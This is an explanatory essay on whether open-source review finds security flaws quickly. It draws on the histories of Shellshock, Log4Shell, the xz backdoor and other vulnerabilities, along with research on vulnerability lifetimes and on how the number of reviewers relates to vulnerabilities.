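Stéphane Chazelas, who worked with Unix systems and knew their shells well, found the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014. In an email headed "How *DID* you find Shellshock?" (Chazelas, 2014), he wrote that he had not read Bash's code or seen anyone attack it. In July he had found a vulnerability in a basic Linux library that also involved environment variables, and that an attacker could reach over a network through a remote login program. Thinking about that route reminded him of Bash's little-known way of passing on definitions, and he wondered how Fox had implemented it. He reasoned that the simplest possible implementation would be a big security hole, and that was the one Fox had used.

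Chazelas reported the flaw that afternoon, and Chet Ramey, who maintained Bash, wrote a first patch within hours. Chazelas noted in his timeline that this patch was easy to bypass. He, Ramey and the security teams of several Linux distributors privately discussed better patches, and Ramey had the final version ready by 16 September. The flaw became public on 24 September.

The repair was inadequate. It stopped Bash from running commands placed after a function definition, but Bash still tried to interpret any variable that looked like a definition, using code that nobody had written with attackers in mind. Another Google researcher, Tavis Ormandy, found a way to exploit this the same day. Researchers soon found four more flaws, including two that Zalewski found quickly with an ordinary fuzzer. Fuzzers could have found such flaws earlier, and Chazelas's discovery gave people a reason to run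 them on Bash.

The many-eyes claim fits the repair of Shellshock much better than its discovery. Wheeler credits open source with letting Florian Weimer of Red Hat publish a more general fix, which restricted Bash to importing definitions from variables with a special kind of name. Several Linux distributors adopted it before Ramey made it official on 27 September. Attackers were also quick to use Shellshock to build a network of hijacked machines.

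Fox was still proud of Bash, and told *Wired* that 27 years of use before anyone found such a bug was "a pretty impressive ratio of usage to bugs found". The flaw had been there for 25 of those years, but millions of people using Bash normally did not trigger it. Chazelas had no reason to think attackers had found it before he did, though he could not rule it out.

### Log4j and the parts nobody put together

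Log4j is a library that keeps logs for programs written in Java. If somebody fails to log in to a website, for example, the website may pass the username they typed to Log4j, which writes it to a file. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, publishes Log4j, and volunteers maintain it.

The flaw known as Log4Shell arose from several features that worked as intended:

1. Log4j could replace a code in curly brackets with the information it stood for, such as the date or the version of Java. Its manual calls this a lookup.
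2. It carried out lookups in the text of the messages it was logging as well as in its own settings.
3. From 2013, one kind of lookup used JNDI, a standard part of Java that fetches things by name, if necessary from another computer.
4. In many versions of Java, what JNDI fetched could include program code, which Java then ran.

An attacker therefore only had to get a program to log text containing a JNDI lookup that pointed to the attacker's own computer. Log4j would contact that computer, fetch whatever code it offered and run it. On *Minecraft* servers, players could do this by typing the text into the chat.

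A user proposed the JNDI lookup in July 2013 and supplied the code. The maintainers accepted it, and Apache released it that September. It was a sensible feature that let administrators keep Log4j's settings in a central place, and the manual described it. Unlike the OpenSSL bug, this flaw was not a missing line that a reviewer could spot.

Some users ran into the dangerous behaviour when they combined Log4j with Camel, another Apache product, and complained that Log4j was replacing codes in their messages that were meant for Camel. The maintainers treated this as a compatibility problem and, in 2016, added an option to turn off lookups in messages. Raymond's account of debugging fits the episode well, since the users' reports led developers to the cause. But nobody asked what a hostile user could do with the same behaviour, and lookups stayed on by default.

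The other half of the attack became public in the same year, when Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh gave a talk called *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land* at the Black Hat security conference in August 2016. They showed that an attacker who controls the name a program looks up through JNDI can often make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. They described a general type of attack and did not discuss Log4j. Anyone who attended the talk and knew Log4j's manual could have put the two together, but nobody reported the combination for another five years.

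Apache credits the discovery of Log4Shell to Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team, who reported it on 24 November 2021, but its advisory does not explain how he found it. Working attack code appeared publicly on 9 December, and Apache published its advisory the next day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, later found attempts to exploit the flaw dating from 1 December, so at least one attacker knew of it before the public did. As with Shellshock, the first fix was incomplete, and Apache issued three further updates that month. American officials estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were at risk.

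The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported on the episode in July 2022. It thought that a review by people trained in secure programming might have caught the problem in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. This is plausible, though such a reviewer would have had to work out the JNDI attack three years before the talk. The problem was much easier to spot after 2016, but by then the feature was old and the maintainers had no new patch to review.

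More readers would have affected the three cases differently. Another dozen careful readers of Seggelmann's patch might well have spotted the missing check. A dozen more reading Bash in 1989 would have had no reason to consider attacks through web servers, which did not yet exist. For Log4j, the number of readers mattered less than whether any of them knew both the library and the attack.

### Three more flaws that lasted

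In 2006 a developer for the Debian Linux distribution removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a memory-checking tool had flagged them. He had first asked about removing them on OpenSSL's public mailing list, where one of OpenSSL's developers was in favour if it helped with debugging. One of the lines fed almost all the randomness into the generator that produces secret keys. Without it, Debian's OpenSSL could produce only 32,768 different keys of a given type and size on a given kind of computer, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The keys worked normally, as the predictable Kerberos keys had ten years earlier.

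The security company Qualys found two other flaws, which let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. One, nicknamed Baron Samedit, was in sudo, a program that lets approved users run commands as the administrator. Sudo added a backslash before special characters in a command and later removed the backslashes. If a user started sudo in an unusual way, it skipped the first step but still did the second, and a backslash at the end of the input made sudo write past the end of its allotted memory. Each step made sense on its own, so a reader had to compare the two to see the flaw.

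The other, PwnKit, was in polkit, which does a similar job to sudo. A program normally receives a list of words when it starts, beginning with its own name. Polkit's developers assumed that this list was never empty, but Linux allowed it to be. A programmer called Ryan Mallon described this bug in a blog post in 2013, but he could not find a way to exploit it. Qualys found one eight years later.

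| Flaw | Entered the code | Made public | Manner of discovery | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian OpenSSL | September 2006 | May 2008 | Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered that the random numbers were predictable | Guessing secret keys |
| Baron Samedit (sudo) | July 2011 | January 2021 | Qualys researchers traced the mismatch between two parts of the code | Full control from an ordinary account |
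| PwnKit (polkit) | May 2009 | January 2022 | Qualys researchers worked out how to exploit an empty list | Full control from an ordinary account |

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 someone planted a backdoor in xz, a set of tools for compressing files, and an engineer caught it about five weeks after the first version containing it came out on 24 February. The backdoor was meant to let its makers into other people's machines through the program that handles remote logins, which loads part of xz on some Linux systems.

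Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident while measuring small differences in the database's speed on a test version of Debian. He wanted the machine otherwise idle, and noticed that the remote-login program was using a surprising amount of processing power, even for attempts that failed at once because the username was wrong. Logins that used to take about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He traced the extra time to xz's code and remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. After investigating further, he announced the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March, before it had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

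Defenders of the many-eyes claim point out that Freund, an outsider to the xz project, could trace a half-second delay into its code and find the cause. With a closed product, he might only have been able to complain to the manufacturer. Critics reply that everyone who was supposed to check xz had already missed the backdoor, and that its discovery depended on one unusually persistent person measuring the right thing. Freund himself said that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences.

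Both descriptions are accurate, but the backdoor case is much closer to what Raymond originally described than Heartbleed was. Freund was running an early version in an unusual way when he noticed a symptom, and the open code helped him find the cause. The backdoor produced that symptom because it did extra work whenever the login program started, whereas the missing check in OpenSSL had no effect until somebody sent a false length. The backdoor's quick discovery is therefore weak evidence that people would quickly find a flaw like Heartbleed, and Freund might not have noticed a backdoor with faster code.

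### What famous cases leave out

People remember these flaws because they were serious and, apart from the xz backdoor, because they lasted. Anyone who picks cases this way will find that review failed, however well it usually works. If Henson had asked Seggelmann for a length check in December 2011, Seggelmann would have added one, and there would have been no Heartbleed. We can't tell from the famous failures whether reviewers catch half of such mistakes or nearly all of them.

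A few of the uneventful cases are known because they involve software similar to the flawed programs. Durumeric and colleagues listed other encryption libraries, several of them also open source, that either rejected false heartbeat requests or had never adopted the feature. The developers of ksh, another shell, had decided against importing definitions the way Bash did, and so avoided Shellshock. These cases are hardly a fair sample either, since people only looked them up after the flaws became news.

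The cases also don't show how open software compares with closed software. Outsiders could reconstruct the history of the Bash flaw to the day because Fox's change log was public. A company that finds a 25-year-old flaw in its own closed-source code can fix it without telling anyone how old it was.

In *Nasty Vulnerability found in Bash*, published the day after Shellshock became public, Schneier (2014) predicted that articles would cite Shellshock and Heartbleed as evidence of a trend in open-source software. He asked for any data beyond "these two instances and the natural human tendency to generalize".

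## How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Open-source projects already held much of the data Schneier asked for, because they keep a dated record of every change to their code. Researchers have used these records to measure the lifetimes of thousands of vulnerabilities, which typically last for years. Their studies are the most direct test of Raymond's claim that bugs are found "quickly".

### Tracing a fix to its origin

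Programmers save their changes in dated batches called commits. The commit that fixed a vulnerability is fairly easy to find, because developers often put the vulnerability's CVE number in the commit message. To find the commit that introduced it, researchers usually work backwards from the fix. Most projects keep their history in a system called Git, whose "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. Researchers run it on the lines that the fix altered and treat the earlier commits that last changed those lines as possible sources of the vulnerability.

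Suppose the cinema's programmer wrote three lines of the code for the quantity box in 2010, and a colleague rewrote a fourth in 2014. In 2020 somebody fixes the flaw by changing all four. Blame gives two dates, and the researcher doesn't know which commit introduced the flaw. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used the most recent date, so they would count from 2014 and report a minimum of six years. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, averaged the dates, giving more weight to commits that contributed more of the lines, so they would count from 2011 and report nine years.

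Often, though, a fix only adds code, as in the cinema example, where the flaw was a missing line. A new line has no history to trace. Li and Paxson excluded the 23% of fixing commits that only added code. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced the lines on either side of the addition, which works if whoever wrote those lines should also have written the missing check.

Both methods give the wrong date if someone has since tidied the lines without changing what they do, because blame then returns the date of the tidying. They also assume that a flaw is introduced on a single date, but *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that on average at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability before it is complete. Shellshock's 25 years include several in which the code existed but no web server exposed it.

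To check the methods, Alexopoulos and colleagues gathered 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. They came from Linux, Apache's web server and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Li and Paxson's method underestimated the average lifetime by 347 days, and the newer method overestimated it by 117 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, but the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. The average for 100 flaws should be within about six months of the true value 95% of the time. Three-quarters of the test cases came from Linux, and eight of the eleven projects in the main study supplied none, so the method could be less accurate for those eight.

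### Eleven projects and 5,914 vulnerabilities

The main study covered 5,914 CVEs in 11 well-known open-source projects, all written mostly in C and C++. Alexopoulos and colleagues could work out a lifetime for 5,436 of them. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, so half the flaws lasted about three years or more. The table lists seven of the projects.

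| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio tools) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (a language for websites) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump (a network monitor) | 3,169 | 3,236 |

More than three-quarters of the vulnerabilities came from Linux, Firefox and Chromium, so the overall average mostly reflects those three projects. If every project counts equally, the average rises to 1,943 days.

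Heartbleed, the best-known example of a flaw that everybody missed, lasted 828 days in OpenSSL's code, less than a third of the average for the project's vulnerabilities.

The table does not show which projects are more secure, because lifetimes rise with the age of the code, and a project that constantly rewrites its code removes some flaws without anyone noticing them. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against comparing projects this way and suggest looking instead at how much younger the vulnerable code is than the rest.

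Li and Paxson found practically no correlation between a vulnerability's severity and its lifetime. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, judged in *Securing the world's software* (2021) that a critical flaw gets through code review as easily as a minor one.

### Why other studies give different figures

Li and Paxson reported much shorter lifetimes. They studied 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects and took the median lifetime in each project. Half of these medians were above 438 days. Their method explains some of the difference because it estimates a minimum lifetime. Most of the projects were also much smaller than Linux or Firefox. Even so, a third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. The oldest had been in Kerberos, the system with the predictable keys, for over 21 years.

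Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, used a later starting point. They argued that attackers can use a flaw only once the software is released, so they measured from the release of the first affected version to the release of the repaired one. The median for 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries was 4.18 years. By library, the median was 1.65 years in GnuTLS, 4.14 in OpenSSL and 12.43 in Mozilla's NSS.

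Alexopoulos and colleagues' median for OpenSSL is 6.9 years, which differs greatly from the other study's figure for the same program. OpenSSL's major versions come out two or three years apart, so new code can wait a long time before release, and only one of the studies includes that wait. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two studies also used different sets of CVEs, and Alexopoulos and colleagues had no hand-traced OpenSSL cases to check their method against.

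GitHub's report covered other kinds of software, mostly packages that programmers download to build websites and applications. It found that vulnerabilities often go undetected for more than four years, and that maintainers then typically publish a fix in just over four weeks. In Stenberg's figures for curl, vulnerabilities also went undetected for much longer than they took to fix.

The lowest average comes from a study of ordinary bugs. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 bugs from 20 years of Linux's history. She traced their origins using the "Fixes" tag, which Linux developers often add to a repair to name the commit that caused the problem. The average lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. Only 158 of her records have a CVE number, so the study provides little direct evidence about vulnerabilities.

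The 885 Linux vulnerabilities that the earlier study traced by hand lasted 3.6 years on average, longer than other bugs did. One would expect this if vulnerabilities cause honest users less trouble. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because developers seldom request a CVE number for a flaw they fix before the next release, so short-lived vulnerabilities are undercounted.

One of Qu's oldest cases shows how a bug can stay hidden in busy code for 19 years. In August 2006, a developer fixed a fault in the part of Linux that tracks network connections, but the fix introduced another. The new bug made Linux miscount how many programs were using a record, so it never deleted the record. Triggering the bug reliably required running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes. Developers fixed it in August 2025.

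### A steady chance of discovery

When Alexopoulos and colleagues plotted the lifetimes, they found that the curve was close to exponential. If the average is 1,501 days, the share of flaws still present after t days is:

e^(−t/1501)

By this formula, about 61% of flaws remain after two years (e^(−0.486) at 730 days), about 30% after five years, and about 9% after ten. Half are gone after 1,041 days. The formula fits the data well up to about 5,000 days and covers only flaws that somebody eventually finds.

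An exponential curve results if every flaw has the same chance of being discovered each year, here about 22%, regardless of its age. A flaw that has been in the code for ten years is then as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced last week. A constant chance of discovery doesn't support the assumption, sometimes made by people who run old software, that any flaw still in it must be too obscure to matter.

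A program gets safer over time if nobody changes it except to fix flaws. If it starts with 100 findable flaws, about 61 remain after two years and 9 after ten. Ten-year-old code is therefore much safer than new code of the same original quality, even though each remaining flaw is as easy to find as it was at the start.

Most projects keep changing, however. If developers add 100 such flaws every year, the number present grows until people are also finding 100 a year. It then levels off at about 411, which is 100 times the average lifetime of 4.11 years. After 20 or 30 years of constant review, the program still contains about 411 flaws, although its old parts have almost none.

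Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that their results are "consistent with the view that all vulnerabilities in a project are equal", but the curve doesn't support a claim that strong. The flaws that are hardest to find are missing from the data because nobody has found them, and there is too little code from the 1990s to show what happens after 20 years. Brady and colleagues' 1/t rule, which requires that flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, could still hold.

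The evidence is also mixed on whether some types of flaw last longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection, a common flaw in websites, and 781 days for buffer overflows, a common memory-safety flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types, but these were not statistically significant when they analysed Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. They concluded that some types are just more common in projects where all vulnerabilities last longer.

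Qu looked only at Linux and found a large difference in how long bugs lasted. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations coincide, lasted 5.1 years on average. Her method of sorting bugs by keywords in developers' messages was crude, but the result is plausible because a flaw that depends on a rare coincidence ought to be harder to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that timing flaws lasted longest among the Linux vulnerabilities they studied, though by a small margin.

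### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A study can count only the flaws that people have already found. This limitation, which statisticians call censoring, can make a project appear to improve when nothing has changed.

Suppose a project's developers add 100 flaws in 2015 and 100 more in 2023. Every flaw has the same 22% chance of being found each year, as in the last example. At the end of 2025, a researcher looks back at ten years of searching for the first batch and two years for the second.

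| Flaws added | Found so far | Still hidden | Average lifetime of those found | Share of those found that took under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91 | 9 | 3.1 years | 24% |
| 2023 | 39 | 61 | 0.9 years | 56% |

The researcher sees only the 91 and the 39. Lifetimes seem to have fallen by more than two-thirds, because a flaw added in 2023 can't yet have lasted longer than two years. The true average for both batches is 4.1 years.

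Qu's data have this pattern. Bugs introduced in 2014 lasted 3.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8. She pointed out the censoring and suggested that the share of bugs found within a year is a fairer measure. That share rose from 31% for 2014 to 69% for 2022, which she called real progress.

The last column of the table shows why this measure has the same problem. The total leaves out the 61 hidden flaws, so flaws found quickly make up a larger share of the rest. Linux developers may well have become faster at finding flaws, because they have had much better testing tools since about 2015, but these percentages don't establish that.

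In her data, none of the 1,033 bugs from 2010 was found within a year, and they lasted 9.9 years on average. Developers surely fixed some of that year's bugs promptly, but those fixes are most likely missing from her data because few developers used the "Fixes" tag at the time.

Grouping flaws by the year of the fix can create the opposite illusion. A team might fix 20 flaws a year, with an average age of two years. If a new tool helps it find and fix ten more that are 15 years old, the average age of that year's fixes jumps to 6.3 years, even though the program has ten fewer flaws than it would have had without the tool. Qu saw a milder effect when she looked only at bugs fixed in 2025. Their average age was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, because developers were clearing a backlog. The old flaws that AI systems found in 2026 will push up that year's averages in the same way.

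*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that after Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. Over the same period, its developers tripled their monthly commits and made the code much simpler. Anyone judging OpenSSL by its CVE count would have thought its security was getting much worse. Walden concluded that a low count may only mean that a project's developers aren't looking very hard for vulnerabilities.

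### Why lifetimes are rising

Among the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the average lifetime of those fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. The increase was clear in Linux, Chromium and Apache's web server. Lifetimes also seemed to rise in four other projects, which had less data, and the remaining four, including Firefox, had no particular trend.

They considered two explanations for why the flaws being found are getting older. The optimistic one is that developers are fixing flaws faster than they add new ones. New flaws are becoming scarce, so a larger share of each year's discoveries are old. A Linux developer had offered this explanation in 2010, when new tools for checking source code were finding what he called ancient vulnerabilities. The pessimistic one is that developers are adding flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws are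 getting older simply because the code is.

Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the pessimistic explanation more likely. They argued that if new flaws were becoming scarce, the curve should gradually change shape, with fewer short lifetimes. They compared the vulnerabilities fixed up to 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020, and each time the curve was still exponential, only more stretched out.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an exponential curve with a higher average is compatible with either explanation. Suppose each flaw takes four years to find on average and developers add 5% fewer flaws every year. Older flaws come from years when developers made more mistakes, so they take up a larger share of each year's fixes. Once the decline has gone on for long enough, the ages of flaws when fixed still follow an exponential curve, but the average is five years instead of four, even though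 the software is getting better.

More encouragingly, Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than code in general, which would not be the case if reviewers were achieving nothing. The gap was widening in Chromium. The researchers took this as a sign that the oldest parts of some projects may be maturing to the point where people rarely find vulnerabilities in them.

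The researchers also expected fuzzing, which became common in open-source projects around 2016, to affect the average lifetime of vulnerabilities. Fuzzers should first find many old flaws, which would raise the average, and then catch new ones soon after they are introduced, which would lower it. Fuzzers are best at finding memory-safety flaws, so the researchers compared these with other vulnerabilities in Linux. Both groups followed much the same trend up to 2020, with neither the expected bump nor the later drop.

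Part of the reason the expected drop hasn't appeared may be that one round of fuzzing doesn't find every flaw, and testers keep finding old ones as they invent new methods. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the hand-traced set were in Linux's code for USB devices, and each had been there for more than 13 years. A researcher found both in 2019 with a fuzzer called syzkaller, having already used it on the USB code in 2017 and reported a batch of flaws then. Another team later found more with a different technique.

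Fuzzing can still be useful despite the absence of a drop, because the data leave out its quickest successes. Syzkaller had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux by the time of the study, but most of those bugs never received a CVE number, often because developers fixed them before the next release.

Vulnerability lifetimes have been rising outside C and C++ too. In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025 on packages in ten programming languages. The average lifetime rose by 85% (95% in their introduction), which they interpret as a possible decline in security. Lifetimes could also have risen because people were working through a backlog, or because the packages had become old enough to contain old flaws.

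### Whether code gets safer as it ages

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla reported that his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery for a whole program over long periods, a bleaker possibility than a constant chance of finding each flaw. If people find ten flaws in the first year and still find ten in the tenth, the supply is not noticeably running out. Anderson's imaginary product with a million bugs would behave like this, because removing ten thousand a year would hardly reduce the total.

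Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They reasoned that if the supply was not running out there, it was presumably not running out anywhere. Their paper, *Milk or Wine* (2006), is named for the question of whether software spoils or improves with age. They traced by hand 140 vulnerabilities from a period of seven and a half years.

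The study concentrated on flaws that were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. These made up 62% of the total. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found by the end. The code was improving, but slowly. Finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, counting only from May 1998, although all of them were already in the code by then.

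An exponential model did not fit Ozment and Schechter's data, although it fitted Alexopoulos and colleagues' data well. But Ozment and Schechter followed one batch of flaws as it shrank, while Alexopoulos and colleagues pooled flaws of every age from 11 projects. Only one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried was acceptable. In that model, the rate of discovery falls more and more gradually, much as the 1/t rule predicts.

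Ozment and Schechter noted that nobody knows how hard people were looking for flaws in OpenBSD in either half of their study. The fall from 58 to 28 could mean that fewer flaws were left or that fewer people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, had the same problem with Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. The number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so it is hard to tell which drove the other.

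The OpenBSD result has held up over a longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both programs had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

Google (2024) made the most optimistic claims, writing that vulnerabilities "decay exponentially" and that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Both numbers come from putting an average vulnerability lifetime into the exponential formula. The lower one uses Alexopoulos and colleagues' average of 4.11 years (e^(5/4.11) ≈ 3.4), and the higher one uses an average of 2.5 years for Android and Chromium. The numbers are therefore no more reliable than the formula and don't add independent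 support for it.

Google has better evidence from Android, its phone operating system. Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent most memory-safety flaws, such as Rust, and left most of the old code alone. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities then fell almost every year, whereas it should have stayed roughly level if the old code had kept producing flaws at the same rate. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had since dropped below 20%. Google had also been making the old code safer in other ways, so ageing can't explain the whole decline.

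Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code had 0.2, based on a single flaw in five million lines. Censoring lowers Rust's figure, because people have had less time to search the newer code. But if the average lifetime is 2.5 years, people should have found a third of the flaws in code only a year old, so censoring can explain very little of a gap this large.

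The Android and OpenBSD results seem to conflict. In OpenBSD, code from before the study made up 61% of the final version and contained 62% of the vulnerabilities, which suggests that old code was no better than new. But the 62% includes flaws found in 1998 and 1999, when that code was newer and made up nearly the whole system, so the figures don't show how many flaws per line it still had by 2005. Much of the code added later also dealt with encryption, which attracts people looking for vulnerabilities.

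Google's optimism is easier to reconcile with Alexopoulos and colleagues' pessimism because Google describes what happens to code once developers stop changing it, while Alexopoulos and colleagues describe whole projects that keep growing. In the earlier example, the old code becomes nearly clean while the program as a whole always has 411 flaws. Android improved because its developers added fewer new memory-safety flaws, which reviewing the existing code could not have achieved by itself.

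People may also report fewer flaws in old code because they have stopped reading it. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this unlikely because they doubted that people looking for flaws treat old code very differently from even older code. Bash is a counterexample, since hardly anyone thought of auditing it before Shellshock. A researcher measuring Bash's maturity in 2013 would have found that its code for importing functions had gone 24 years without a reported vulnerability.

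## Whether code with more reviewers has fewer vulnerabilities

The flaw in Bash's function-importing code lasted 25 years partly because hardly anyone read that code. If reading exposes flaws, code that many people work on or review should have fewer vulnerabilities than code that few people touch. Researchers have tested this by comparing individual files, whole projects, and open and closed software. Several studies found more vulnerabilities in code that more people worked on or reviewed. But such code is unusual in other ways too, and most of the studies can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having more people.

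### Files that many people change

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, asked whether Linus's law has a limit beyond which extra developers become "too many cooks in the kitchen". They studied the version of Linux in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, and their follow-up work added PHP and the network traffic analyzer Wireshark. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gave figures for all three. He counted the developers who had changed each file in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked which files needed a security fix in the years after it.

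In Linux, 44.4% of the files changed by nine or more developers were vulnerable, about fifteen times the 2.9% rate among the rest. Few files had that many developers, and they made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable files. When the threshold was lowered to six developers, files above it were about four times as likely to be vulnerable as the others.

| | Linux | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
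| Files changed in the period | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers, other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes, vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes, other files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

These counts are useful for deciding which files to inspect. Inspecting roughly the 10% of each program's files with the most developers would have covered 53% of the vulnerable files in Linux, 58% in Wireshark and 63% in PHP.

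They are a poor test of Linus's law, though. Meneely counted the people who changed a file, any of whom may have added a flaw, and the records don't show who read it. The last two rows of the table suggest that the number of changes could also explain the link. Vulnerable files in Linux had 2.3 times as many developers as other files, but 3.6 times as many changes. Meneely tested each measure separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether extra developers do harm when the number of changes stays the same.

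Meneely also found that vulnerable files were more likely to have developers who were busy with many other files, which fits the idea that divided attention lets mistakes through. Vulnerable files were also more likely to be worked on by groups of developers who otherwise had little to do with each other. He thought this second result partly supported Raymond, because groups that don't work together can't pool their different points of view. But a file that every group needs to edit is probably central and complicated, and that alone could make it more vulnerable.

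### Why important code looks worse

Suppose the cinema's website has one file that handles payments and another that displays the opening hours. Programmers edit the payments file constantly and the opening-hours file rarely, and one edit in ten introduces a vulnerability. Twenty reviewers catch half of the vulnerabilities in the payments file before release, while two reviewers miss the only one in the opening-hours file. After release, thieves and security researchers search the payments file thoroughly, and nobody searches the other.

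| | Payments | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 100 | 10 |
| Reviewers | 20 | 2 |
| Flaws introduced | 10 | 1 |
| Flaws left after review | 5 | 1 |
| Flaws later found and published | 4 | 0 |

Anyone studying the site from outside sees four vulnerabilities in the file with 20 reviewers and none in the file with two. Review appears to do harm, even though it halved the number of flaws in the payments file.

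Dividing by the number of edits corrects only part of this. The payments file actually has 5 flaws left per 100 edits, and the opening hours file has 10. But the outsider can count only published flaws, which come to 4 per 100 edits for the payments file and none for the opening hours file. The number of known flaws depends on how much attention the code gets as well as on its quality, and no adjustment for a file's size or activity removes that problem.

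A researcher can use a program to search every file equally hard. *Linus's Law*, a 2019 paper on GitHub projects, used tools that scan source code for programming flaws. In seven popular Java projects, files with more contributors tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the number of flaws did not correlate with the number of forks, which the paper used as a proxy for the number of developers. Forks are copies of a project that people make, often to work on it. Scanning tools miss many flaws, as Heartbleed showed, and they don't correct for busy files getting more edits. Still, the Python result is a useful check on claims that having more developers goes with either more flaws or fewer.

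Comparing whole projects is also difficult because a project may have started reviewing carefully in response to vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) used automatic scores of security practices to predict the number of vulnerabilities reported in JavaScript and Python packages. Code review was one of the four most important practices for the predictions. However, a practice can help predict the number of vulnerabilities without reducing it, and the paper warns that vulnerability data are scarce and that flaws may take a long time to surface after a practice changes.

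### Counting reviewers in Chromium

In 2014, Meneely and colleagues studied 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, along with 185,948 commits and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously reviewed vulnerability fixes.

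The first result has the same problem as the cinema's payments file. Every change to a file brings another review and often another reviewer, so files that change often collect more reviewers. The second result is harder to dismiss. A sensible project assigns its security-minded reviewers to its riskiest files, which would make those reviewers look less effective than they are. They still did better, so their experience probably helped.

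Even a count of reviewers can overstate how many people looked at the code. Software Archeology @ RIT (2014), working notes from the Rochester Institute of Technology on Chromium's history, reported that about 59.9% of reviews had a named reviewer who took no part.

Comparing single reviews is fairer than comparing the whole histories of files, because the number of people reviewing one change doesn't grow with time. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A Security Perspective on Code Review*, did this for Chromium, using 114 security problems that reviewers had caught and 71 that they had missed. Reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at catching them. Only about 1% of the comments in Chromium's reviews concerned security, and the share was similar in OpenStack and Qt.

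A larger comparison did not find the same benefit. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers missed one. All the reviews were from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. After controlling for other differences between the reviews, they found that the number of reviewers had no significant effect. The best predictor was how many folders of code the change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss flaws in changes that touched more folders. They were more likely to catch flaws when the review lasted longer or when the developers involved had often reviewed each other's work.

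Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps they get the hardest changes, or more changes than they can read properly. This finding doesn't contradict the earlier result about security experience, since someone can approve thousands of changes without working on a vulnerability.

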